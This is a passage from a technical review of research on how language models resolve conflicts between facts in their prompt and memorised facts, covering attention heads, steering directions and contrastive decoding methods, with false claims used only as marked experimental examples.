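| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Average of eight models | 49.7% → 93.7% | 50.3% → 88.8% |

The heads identified with prompts about capitals also affected other relations, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, removing context heads raised the rate of memorised answers from 42 to 74 per cent for official languages, but only from 37 to 51 per cent for the country a subject belongs to. Jin and colleagues call the heads universal, which seems too strong for results this uneven. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions, and they didn't test what else the models lose without them.

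### Heads whose effect reverses

Li and colleagues tested whether heads keep their roles when the false claim takes a different form. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they removed one head at a time and measured the change in each answer's probability, once with a single false sentence about a capital and once with a fluent false passage. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the in-context answer's probability after the single sentence:

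| Head removed | Sentence: in-context answer | Sentence: memorised answer | Passage: in-context answer | Passage: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

For L9H3 and L13H5, every effect of removing the head changes sign when the prompt contains the passage instead of a single sentence. Li and colleagues call all four heads context heads, but removing them after a single sentence helps the in-context answer, which would make them memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. Whichever label is right, the reversal counts against the idea that heads have fixed roles. It is unlikely to be a side effect of measuring probabilities, because the two answers moved in opposite directions each time.

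Whole layers were similarly inconsistent. Li and colleagues removed the attention output of each of the model's 26 layers in turn. Only six of these removals made the memorised answer more probable in all three conditions, which were no false claim, a false sentence and a false passage. Removing an MLP block had this effect for only one block.

The effects of removing individual heads also didn't sum when the researchers removed several together. With a false passage in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of the ten removals helped on its own. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently from when the researchers tested them.

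Heads do seem to keep their roles through instruction tuning. Pandere and colleagues gave each head an index based on how much it directly raises each answer's logit:

S = (pull towards in-context answer − pull towards memorised answer) / (sum of the sizes of both pulls)

The index is +1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. Only two or three heads in each of the three model families changed sign after tuning. Suppressing the five strongest context heads lowered the in-context rate by 31 points in the base Llama model, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect.

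This is good evidence that particular heads matter, but it doesn't contradict the reversals. Pandere and colleagues compared models before and after tuning on prompts of the same form, whereas Li and colleagues varied the form of the prompt within the same model. A head could keep its role through tuning and still reverse it when the prompt is a passage instead of a sentence.

### Why running the model twice helps

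Li and colleagues' method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), allows for these changing roles. It first uses four example facts to choose about five heads whose outputs can be scaled up or down to favor the desired answer under every form of conflict. It then runs the model twice on each new prompt. The first run is normal and saves the chosen heads' outputs. The second run adds each saved output, multiplied by a number that is often negative, to the same head's new output.

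A small theoretical model shows why the saved outputs help. It has two layers with one head each. The first head records the previous token at each position, as in induction. The second can either copy a word from the prompt or recall a fact about the subject, and which effect is larger depends on four constants:

the model copies if exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄, and otherwise recalls the fact

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the copied word and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the memorised fact. Li and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces a head that writes both.

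Suppose the second head normally adds 4 to London's logit and 1 to Warsaw's. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy, so it adds 0 to London's logit and 3 to Warsaw's. Both heads look like context heads when tested one at a time, but removing both also removes the 3 that the second head would add to Warsaw's logit. JuICE instead subtracts the second head's saved output from its new output, which gives 0 − 4 = −4 for London and 3 − 1 = +2 for Warsaw.

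The table below shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six relations. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only capital cities. The single-run version is the same method without the saved outputs.

| Model and method | No false claim | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma, Jin and colleagues' method | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
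| Gemma, single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Jin and colleagues' method | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, single run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

In Llama 2, removing a fixed set of heads works as well as JuICE when the false claim is a single sentence. For that model, the hypothesis of fixed groups is therefore a reasonable approximation for the kind of prompt it came from, and fails mainly on passages. In Gemma, removing a fixed set works much worse than JuICE even on single sentences.

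### One direction that switches the answer

Other researchers have looked for a signal in the residual stream that determines which source later components use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which each prompt contains a false claim, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 did so for 85 to 95 per cent of questions.

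They then took two prompts that differed only in the instruction and patched attention outputs at the last position from one into the other, looking for a small set of layers that would change the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The in-context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so these earlier layers probably carry the instruction rather than the answer.

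The next step was to find a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16 that carries this choice. The method replaces only the part of the vector that lies along u:

h(new) = h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u

Here h comes from the prompt being processed and h′ from the one with the opposite instruction. Training adjusts the unit vector u so that the swap makes the model give the answer that fits the opposite instruction. The model's parameters don't change.

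Minder and colleagues then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand in one layer, to 6 for context and −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer in both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent when it had written instructions.

The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned Llama model without the extra fine-tuning. With it, the model scored 73 per cent, much better than with written instructions. The direction also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples, but without examples the model scored 0 per cent. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral, though they had to find a separate one for each model family.

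Versions of Llama whose values along u differed more between the two instructions also did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that successful models normally use u to choose. A model that can't tell the two instructions apart would have similar values along u and do badly even if it didn't use u to choose.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without any instructions or training. They averaged the residual stream at the last position over questions with and without a conflicting passage, and subtracted:

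v = average h(question alone) − average h(passage and question)

Adding a positive multiple of v favours the memorised answer, and a negative multiple favours the in-context one. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a direction calculated on one dataset raised the rate of memorised answers from 16 to 84 per cent on ParaConflict, but only from 36 to 39 per cent on CounterFact. Within ParaConflict, a direction calculated from single false sentences also changed the answers to questions that followed a passage. The heads that Li and colleagues studied reversed between these two forms of prompt, so a stable direction may well coexist with changing heads, though the experiments used different models.

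This direction may have more to do with the presence of a passage than with a choice between sources. At a multiple of 1, adding v turns the average vector with a passage into the average vector without one. When Lou and colleagues calculated v using irrelevant text instead of conflicting passages, adding it still raised ParaConflict's memorised rate to 74 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent for conflicting passages in the same test. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require conflict. The directions from different kinds of text were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism.

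Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, controlled better for the presence of the answer. Both of their contexts contain the false answer, but only one connects it to the subject of the question. They took the difference between the average vectors for the two contexts, multiplied it by 30, and added it at the false answer's position. This raised the share of true answers on one dataset from near zero to 66 per cent in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 25 per cent in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

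Making the models copy took only a tenth of that strength and worked at several positions. Making them recall worked only at the position of the false answer and sharply reduced the fluency of the text. Yu and colleagues also found it harder to push a model towards memory than towards context. Adding 30 times a normal difference puts the vector far outside its usual range, so this result shows that the change can alter the answer but doesn't show what normally decides it.

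### Heads that read the question

Dividing heads into memory heads and context heads leaves out the heads that work out what the question asks. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their method works backwards through the network from the answer's logit, dividing the logit among the components that contributed to it. They labelled the 100 heads that contributed most to answers copied from a false document, relative to answers from memory, as in-context heads. They labelled the 100 at the other end of the ranking as parametric heads, which store facts.

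Removing in-context heads from Llama also made it worse at answering questions when no document was provided. This suggests that the heads do more than copy from documents, so Kahardipraja and colleagues divided them by what they attend to. Task heads draw mostly on the question and are most active in middle layers. Retrieval heads draw on the answer in the document and are most active in later layers.

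They tested each type by making it act where it normally wouldn't, and compared the results with those for random heads. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Type of head | Test | Success | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Insert outputs saved from a question about one person into another person's biography with no question; the model should answer the missing question | 95% | 18% |
| Retrieval | Increase attention to a poem title hidden in a biography; the model should copy the title | 93% | 16% |
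| Parametric | Insert outputs saved from a statement about one person into a question about another; the model should give the first person's details | 39% | 7% |

The evidence is strong for task and retrieval heads and weaker for parametric heads, perhaps because a stored fact is also spread across MLP blocks. However, the task heads found on questions didn't work for translation, which relied on a different set.

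Task heads encode that the question is about a capital, which the model needs whether it copies London from the prompt or recalls Warsaw from memory. Removing a task head could therefore lower the probability of either answer. Kahardipraja and colleagues also found heads that don't specialise in memory or context. They counted only positive contributions to the answer, so their map would leave out heads that mainly lower a logit, such as the copy suppression heads in GPT-2.

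### MLP blocks that restore the memorised answer

Attention may not be the only source of these conflicts. Jeripity Venkata describes causal evidence from Sun and colleagues (2025) for two faults that cause models to ignore a document they were given. The first is that copying heads attend to the right words but fail to retain the information as the model writes its answer. The second is that MLP blocks then add too much memorised knowledge to the residual stream and override what the heads copied. If this happened in the Poland example, the model could still answer Warsaw even if a context head worked correctly.

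MLP blocks appear to play a smaller role in experiments on short answers. When Jin and colleagues removed late MLP blocks from GPT-2 XL, its answers about capitals hardly changed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that process both images and text when the image contradicts what the model has learned. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of attention heads influenced whether the model's answer followed the image or what it had learned, while the effects of MLP blocks were weaker and varied between models.

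These results may not conflict with Sun and colleagues' findings. In most tests of memory and context heads, the answer is the next word or two, so a copying head has to work only once. A model that summarises a document has to keep drawing on it for many sentences, which gives MLP blocks more chances to override the document. Testing this would require removing the same blocks during both short and long answers.

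### How a switch could make heads change roles

A model could have both a single decision signal and heads whose roles seem to change. Suppose the residual stream contains a signal s, which is +1 when the model should use the context and −1 when it should use memory. A later head reads s and adds 2s to London's lead over Warsaw. When s is +1, removing the head lowers London's lead by 2, so the head looks like a context head. When s is −1, removing it raises London's lead by 2, so it looks like a memory head, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

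Minder and colleagues suggest something similar for layer 24 in Llama, which the model needs to produce either answer. They think this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the signal from earlier layers. The Gemma heads also reverse in the direction this account predicts. L9H3 works against the in-context answer after a single false sentence and supports it after a passage, and passages make models follow the context more often.

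But heads could change roles without any such signal. In Li and colleagues' two-layer model, no component represents a decision. The second head both copies and recalls, and the stronger effect determines the answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tentatively proposes a similar mechanism for contradictions within a model's own memory, in which separate circuits retrieve different facts and the most strongly activated circuit determines the answer. Steering along a direction could work in such a model too, by strengthening one process or weakening the other.

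An experiment could distinguish these accounts using two prompts that ask the same question and give the same false answer, one in a single sentence and the other in a passage. The experimenter would copy only the value along the proposed direction from the passage prompt into the single-sentence prompt, then remove L9H3. If a shared signal sets the head's role, copying the value should move the answer towards the context, and removing L9H3 should then lower the in-context answer's probability, as it does with a real passage. If the role depends on the text itself, L9H3 should keep suppressing the in-context answer.

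### Swapping naturally occurring values

Shih and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the first half of this one, but varied authority instead of length. Their prompts presented the same false claim either as definite or as an unverified rumour. They calculated the authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so it couldn't simply encode a preference for context over memory. They then swapped the values along this direction between matched prompts with false claims, one layer at a time, at eight layers.

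If p(H) and p(L) are the in-context rates with high and low authority, and an arrow marks a swapped value, their measure is

gap closure = {[p(L←H) − p(L)] + [p(H) − p(H←L)]} / [p(H) − p(L)]

The swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions closed almost none of it. Because the swapped values came from unedited runs, these results are better evidence of how the models normally work than results from adding a large vector.

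The measure adds the effects of two swaps, so a perfect switch, which would make the two kinds of prompt exchange their in-context rates, would score 200 per cent. On average, each swap in Qwen therefore reproduced about a third of the effect of authority. Steering looks far more powerful, because adding four times the authority difference at one layer raised the in-context rate for rumours from 14 to 76 per cent. An experimenter who tried only steering could easily overestimate how much the model relies on this direction.

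The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. Shih and colleagues compared questions about the colours of things with questions about what objects are made of. On the materials questions, a direction learned from colours closed only 9 per cent of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57 per cent. However, inserting values from colour prompts along the materials direction closed 68 per cent. Average values for high and low authority worked just as well as values from individual prompts. The two tasks therefore seem to use a similar high-or-low signal but represent it along different directions.

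A direction can also carry information that has little effect on the answer. A direction learned on questions about US states and tested on questions about countries, or the reverse, separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, but swapping values along it barely changed the answers at any layer. These swaps changed one layer at a time, while the colour experiment changed eight, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

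Adding more directions to the swap clearly influences the answer, but there is no good evidence that the extra directions represent authority. With four directions at each layer, the average swap on new colour questions reproduced 84 per cent of the effect of authority, up from 33 per cent with one. But directions calculated after shuffling the authority labels did at least as well in 66 of 99 trials.

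These results make it unlikely that one fixed direction acts as a switch for all factual questions. They fit better with signals that are spread over several layers, differ between tasks and account for part of the choice. Shih and colleagues measured how the swaps changed the answers but not how they changed the roles of individual heads, so the second half of the experiment has yet to be done. ParaConflict already has the matched sentences and passages needed for it, and L9H3 and L13H5 are obvious heads to test first.

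## Using the logit shift to steer the answer during decoding

Changing a head or a direction requires access to the inside of the network. Contrastive decoding needs only the output logits. It compares two predictions for the next token and exaggerates the difference between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used this to make models rely more on supplied facts, and named the method context-aware decoding (CAD). For every token of the answer, the model runs once with the context and once without it. It then samples the token from

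softmax[(1 + α) × logits with context − α × logits without context]

Each token's new score is its logit with the context plus α times its logit shift, where α sets the strength of the steering and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. The runs with and without the context both include the tokens generated so far. The unknown constants in the two lists of logits don't affect the token probabilities, because they change every token's score by the same amount.

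In the invented Poland example, the context shifts Warsaw's logit from 6 to 6.5 and London's from 1 to 7, and leaves Kraków's at 3. With α = 1, the new logits are 7, 13 and 3, and London's probability rises from 0.62 to over 0.99. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

new probability ∝ p(with context) × [p(with context) / p(without context)]^α

The context makes London about 97 times as probable and Warsaw 0.39 times as probable. Multiplying their probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives the same answer as the logits.

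CAD matters most when a context changes the logits without changing the top answer. For example, if London's logit had risen only to 6, just below Warsaw's, CAD would still have put London ahead, by 11 to 7.

Shi and colleagues tested this kind of steering on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a Natural Questions passage with another name of the same type. With α = 1, the share of answers that exactly matched the replacement rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent in the original 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. In FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model, it rose only from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent. With the unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent. Its training had included Natural Questions, so its memory often agreed with those passages.

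### Harm from a fixed strength

Suppose the passage correctly calls Warsaw the capital and also mentions Kraków. Warsaw's logit rises from 6 to 7 and Kraków's from 3 to 6, while London's stays at 1. Ordinary decoding gives Warsaw a probability of 0.73. CAD with α = 1 changes the logits to 8 for Warsaw and 9 for Kraków, which makes Kraków the most probable answer. Warsaw already had a probability of 0.947 without the passage, so the ratio of its probability with the passage to its probability without it can't exceed 1.06. That ratio can be much larger for a word that was improbable without the passage.

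Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, report a real case of this kind. They asked Llama-3.1-8B who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man* and gave it a passage that lists Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice. Ordinary sampling produced the correct answer, Rashida Jones, but CAD produced the character's name, Zooey Rice.

To measure the harm CAD does when a passage agrees with the model, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, edited passages to contain the answer that Llama-3 70B already gave. CAD lowered accuracy on these from 88.2 to 64.0 per cent, but raised it from 51.6 to 79.6 per cent on NQ-Swap, where passages are altered to conflict with what the model has learned. It reordered the 20 most probable tokens about as much when there was no conflict as when there was one.

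Some of this lost accuracy comes from CAD also amplifying shifts in the tokens that continue or end an answer, rather than from choosing a different fact. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, found that strong contrast made Llama-3 8B add text copied from the passage after the correct answer "Sudan". It also made Qwen2.5-7B shorten "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and sometimes made Mistral-7B produce rows of underscores. Exact matching counts all of these as wrong.

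Jiang and colleagues also gave models passages with wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly from memory. The models answered at most 0.75 per cent of these questions correctly with CAD and only 1 to 5 per cent with ordinary decoding, so even without CAD they followed the false passages almost every time.

### Rules that adapt the strength

AdaCAD sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the context, measured in bits so that it lies between 0 and 1. In the Poland example, α is 0.39, which gives London a probability of 0.93. Across six question-answering datasets, Llama-3 70B averaged 66.5 per cent with ordinary decoding, 55.8 with CAD and 68.7 with AdaCAD. But on NQ-Swap, AdaCAD achieved only a little over half of CAD's gain. The divergence is an imperfect sign of conflict, since its highest value during an answer averaged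 0.45 on conflicting passages and 0.28 on passages that agreed with the model.

COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, tries to identify conflicting tokens individually. Its starting point is the entropy of the prediction without the context, which is the average of −log p over possible next tokens. If the context agrees with the model's knowledge, a token's −log p with the context should be close to this entropy. Tokens outside set limits count as conflicting:

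score = log p(without) + α × [log p(with) − log p(without)], if not conflicting

score = log p(with) + α × [log p(with) − log p(without)], if conflicting

Yuan and colleagues used α = 1, which makes the first line the ordinary score with the context and the second line CAD. With FLAN-T5 3B, COIECD raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 46.0 to 48.8 per cent, while CAD lowered it to 38.9 per cent.

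The published rule may not detect conflicts in the way its explanation suggests. It applies a softmax to the differences from the entropy before setting the limits, and this removes the entropy because it is the same for every token. With the published settings, the leading tokens then count as conflicting whenever at least two have more than a quarter of the top token's probability. The rule therefore tests whether the model is undecided after reading the context, not whether the context disagrees with the model's memory.

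CK-PLUG, which *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduced, uses the change in confidence:

confidence gain = entropy without context − entropy with context

If the gain is negative, the context has made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats this as a conflict. It then scores the leading tokens by

score = β × log p(without) + (1 − β) × log [p(with) / p(without)]

At β = 0.5 the score is half of log p(with), so the ranking doesn't change. Higher values favour memory and lower values favour the context. When Llama-3 8B gave either the memorised answer or the one in an altered Natural Questions passage, it gave the memorised one 43.5 per cent of the time. With CK-PLUG, this share ranged from 9.9 per cent at β = 0 to 71.9 per cent at β = 1.

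An automatic version computes β by dividing the entropy with the context by the sum of the two entropies. With ordinary retrieved passages, it raised the same model's accuracy from 45.2 to 46.5 per cent on Natural Questions and from 43.1 to 46.7 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Jiang and colleagues' method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), compares the highest probability in the model's prediction with the context to the highest in its prediction without it. If the probability is higher with the context, ARR works like AdaCAD. Otherwise, it moves the prediction back towards the one without the context. ARR raised the share of correct answers after false passages to between 16 and 33 per cent.

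The rules disagree about the Poland example:

| Rule | London's score minus Warsaw's | London's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| CAD, α = 1 | +6.0 | Over 0.99 |
| COIECD, α = 1 | +6.0 | Over 0.99 |
| AdaCAD | +2.6 | 0.93 |
| ARR | −1.6 | 0.16 |
| CK-PLUG, automatic | −2.5 | 0.07 |

ARR and CK-PLUG give the right answer here because the model was more certain without the context. But a true report that Poland had moved its capital could produce the same logits, and both rules would reject it. Entropy and divergence measure how a prediction changed, so they can't establish whether the passage is true.

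### A comparison on six models

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent comparison. Its authors tested six instruction-tuned Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, and chose one strength per method using questions separate from the test set. The counterfactual passages came from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support false answers. The ordinary passages came from Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA. Scores are accuracy for FaithEval and word overlap with the expected answer for the rest. The table also includes factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), which Lee, Park and Lim evaluated using the same runs.

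| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

AdaCAD avoids CAD's loss on ordinary passages but keeps less than half of CAD's gain on counterfactual ones. COIECD behaves almost exactly like CAD. The comparison doesn't include CK-PLUG.

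CAD's loss of 2.1 points is much smaller than its loss in the earlier tests, probably partly because the models were instruction-tuned and the scoring gave partial credit for overlapping words. But the loss grew to 7.7 points when Lee, Park and Lim doubled the strength, α, from 1 to 2.

Accept-or-Repair keeps the ordinary answer if it appears in the passage, and otherwise tries up to two contrastive methods. This works because, on ordinary passages, changes to answers already in the passage lowered CAD's score by 3.4 points, while changes to other answers raised it by 1.3. However, an answer such as "Zooey Rice" can pass this check without the passage supporting it.

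FCD addresses a different problem, which is that CAD's second prompt usually lacks both the passage and the instruction to use it, so the logit shift mixes their effects. In separate tests, Lee, Park and Lim replaced the instruction with one to ignore the passage, and the passage with one from another question. Replacing only the passage reproduced a median of 85 per cent of the drop in log-probability that CAD's second prompt caused, so most of the shift that CAD amplifies comes from the passage.

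Even so, a method could score well on NQ-Swap just by favouring words from the passage, since the replacement answer is one of them.

### Distracting passages

CAD amplifies the whole logit shift, including the part caused by contextual entrainment. In the invented control example above, the word "London" alone reduced Warsaw's lead over London from 5 to 2. CAD with α = 1 would shift the scores by another 3 in London's favor, putting London ahead by 1 even though the prompt makes no claim about Poland.

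Measured shifts suggest that this would happen less often. Applying the CAD formula with α = 1 to Niu and colleagues' averages for Llama-3.1-8B reduces the correct answer's lead from 8.3 to 3.2 over a random word from the prompt, and from 4.5 to 1.1 over a word from a related fact. The correct answer would still usually stay ahead, but a wrong word could overtake it on prompts where its initial lead was smaller.

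Tests with retrieved text confirm that distraction is a problem. In *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four models the top search result for each question. When this passage lacked the answer, CAD lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 36.0 to 27.3 per cent. It also lowered accuracy when the passage contained the answer, from 86.9 to 72.5 per cent, so distraction can't explain all of the harm.

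Kim and colleagues' alternative, adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD), gives the context less weight when the context makes the prediction less certain. ACD scored 43.8 and 89.2 per cent on the same two groups. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) likewise found, for questions about images, that a fixed-strength contrast worked well with good search results but less well as the results got worse.

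*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) tests decoding methods on questions that models already answer correctly and confidently without a passage. One question is when the United States normalised relations with China, and the distracting passage mentions a major announcement in 1978. CAD, AdaCAD and a later adaptive rule called *CoCoA* (2025) all gave 1978 instead of the correct answer, 1 January 1979. Ordinary decoding with the passage made the same mistake, so the contrast didn't cause it.

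Another example shows more clearly that contrastive decoding can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A passage correctly says that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore. Ordinary decoding gave Gambon as the answer, but all three contrastive methods gave Richard Harris, the first actor in the role.

Tao and Agrawal use the prediction without the context whenever it is similar to the prediction with the context and the model is confident. This is safe but has little benefit, raising the score on counterfactual passages by only 0.3 points in Lee, Lee and colleagues' comparison.

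*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked seven techniques on 11 models and found the same trade-off. No technique worked well across relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. ACD helped with irrelevant passages but did worse on conflicting ones. Removing memory heads with Jin and colleagues' method had the opposite effect.

To amplify a claim without amplifying the repeated word, CAD could use the earlier control sentence, "The capital of Chile is London", in its second prompt. If Warsaw led by 2 with this prompt, as it did with the bare word, the contrast would add only 2.5 to London's lead instead of 5.5, and London would still lead by 3. If the first prompt contained only the word "London", the contrast would add almost nothing, so Warsaw would stay ahead. Researchers can build this control for a knowledge conflict because they know the rival answer in advance. With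 a new passage, a system would first have to identify which words in the passage might be the answer.

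## Whether a higher score means the fact has been taken in

If London's score rises after the prompt "The capital of Poland is London", context-aware decoding amplifies the rise whatever its cause. At least four processes could produce the same rise. The model may repeat "London" because the word is in the prompt. It may complete a repeated sentence the way it ended before, as an induction head does. It may go along with the claim without accepting it, as a reader of a fantasy novel can say who rules an invented country. Or it may treat the claim as true and reason from it.

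These processes predict different results when the prompt or the question changes:

| What the model does | The prompt denies that the capital is London | The question uses new words | The question asks which river runs through Poland's capital | The user asks whether the claim is really true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes a word | London still rises | London still rises | The Thames gains nothing from the claim | No prediction |
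| Completes a sentence | "Not" rises instead | The rise mostly disappears | No change | No prediction |
| Answers within a pretence | London doesn't rise | London rises | The Thames rises | No |
| Treats the claim as true | London doesn't rise | London rises | The Thames rises | Yes |

The word "London" may raise the logit for "Thames" by association, so the river question also needs a control prompt with the same word, such as "The capital of Chile is London." A model can do several of these things at once, because their effects add up in the same logit.

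### Denying the claim

Fouilhé and colleagues compared the claim with its denial ("The capital of Poland is not London") in the Pythia models, using 2,000 prompts per condition. The table shows how often each model gave the city in the prompt a higher probability than the real capital. In the last column, 128 tokens about plant cells separate the statement from the question.

| Pythia model | Claim → denial, question follows directly | Claim → denial, plant-cell text in between |
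|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% → 97% | 93% → 94% |
| 410M | 89% → 81% | 90% → 84% |
| 1B | 84% → 68% | 70% → 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% → 27% | 95% → 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% → 9% | 93% → 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% → 23% | 81% → 52% |
| 12B | 51% → 9% | 62% → 26% |

The smallest model treated the claim and the denial alike, as it would if it were only echoing. The word "not" generally made more difference in larger models, but some unrelated text before the question could undo much of its effect. In Pythia-2.8B, the denied city won 9 per cent of the time when the question came directly after the statement and 64 per cent when the plant-cell text came between them. With the same text in between, the city in the positive claim won 93 per cent of the time, but since the denied city also won so often, this is poor evidence that the model had accepted the claim.

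These figures don't directly show whether London's score rises after a denial, because they compare only two cities and include no run without a statement. In a separate test with no statement, every model preferred the true answer to a random alternative at least half the time. The smallest model chose the wrong city 97 per cent of the time, so the mention almost certainly raised that city's score relative to the right one's. Pythia-12B's 9 per cent is ambiguous, because the model might choose the wrong city about that often without any statement.

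Adding the missing run would make it possible to split the effect. If "gap" is London's logit minus Warsaw's, then

total effect = (gap after denial − gap without statement) + (gap after claim − gap after denial)

Suppose the gap is −5 without a statement, −3 after the denial and +0.5 after the claim. London gains 5.5 after the claim, but it gains 2 even after the denial, so only the other 3.5 depends on whether the sentence contains "not".

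### Rewording the question

If a model has linked London to Poland, the link should affect its answer to any question about Poland's capital. Many models fail this test. Qwen3-32B gave the memorised capital 2.1 per cent of the time when the prompt ended with the original question, but 95.2 per cent when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

That failure doesn't show that the model was only completing a sentence. With the plant-cell text in the prompt, "I learned that the capital of Poland is" brought the in-context rate close to 100 per cent in most Pythia models. "Of course, the capital of Poland is" kept it at 20 per cent or below in Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters. Both endings repeat the same words from the false sentence, so copying the word that followed them should favour London equally. The difference may arise because "I learned" suggests that the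 speaker has just been told something, and the model continues the text as that speaker would.

A rewording test is better if its answer doesn't appear in the claim. For example, Du, Kümpel and colleagues used paired yes-or-no questions, which a model can't pass by repeating "London". It can still pass by answering as if the claim were true, without having taken it in as a fact.

### What follows from the new fact

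A consequence test checks whether a model can work out something that follows from the prompt but isn't stated in it. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, using entities the models could not have seen in training. They put a one-sentence definition of the entity before a sentence with a gap. For example, after a definition of *Dracula* as a horror series, the model had to choose "scared" from several words to complete "Dracula makes me feel". As a control, they replaced the definition with that of a different entity.

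| Model | No definition | Right definition | Random definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 34.1% | 60.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 32.9% | 64.1% | 26.5% |
| T5-large | 42.9% | 73.5% | 42.4% |

The right definition clearly helped, and the control shows that extra text alone did not. But the definition contained the answer in 92 of the 170 items, so the models could get some of those items right by copying.

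The second test, on sentences from Wikipedia, makes this problem clearer. It measures perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. Definitions reduced GPT-Neo's perplexity from 38.8 to 22.5 on the full set, a gain of about 0.5 nats per token. On a set in which the definition always contained the answer, perplexity fell from 21.1 to 3.2, a gain of about 1.9 nats. When the definition didn't contain the answer, perplexity hardly changed for most sentences. These small, early models benefited from a definition mostly when it supplied the missing words.

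Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, was meant to test methods that change a model's parameters, but putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results. One example adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy with the fact in the prompt, for recent true facts and for false facts about random and popular subjects.

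| Test | Example | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implication | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Indirect description of the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
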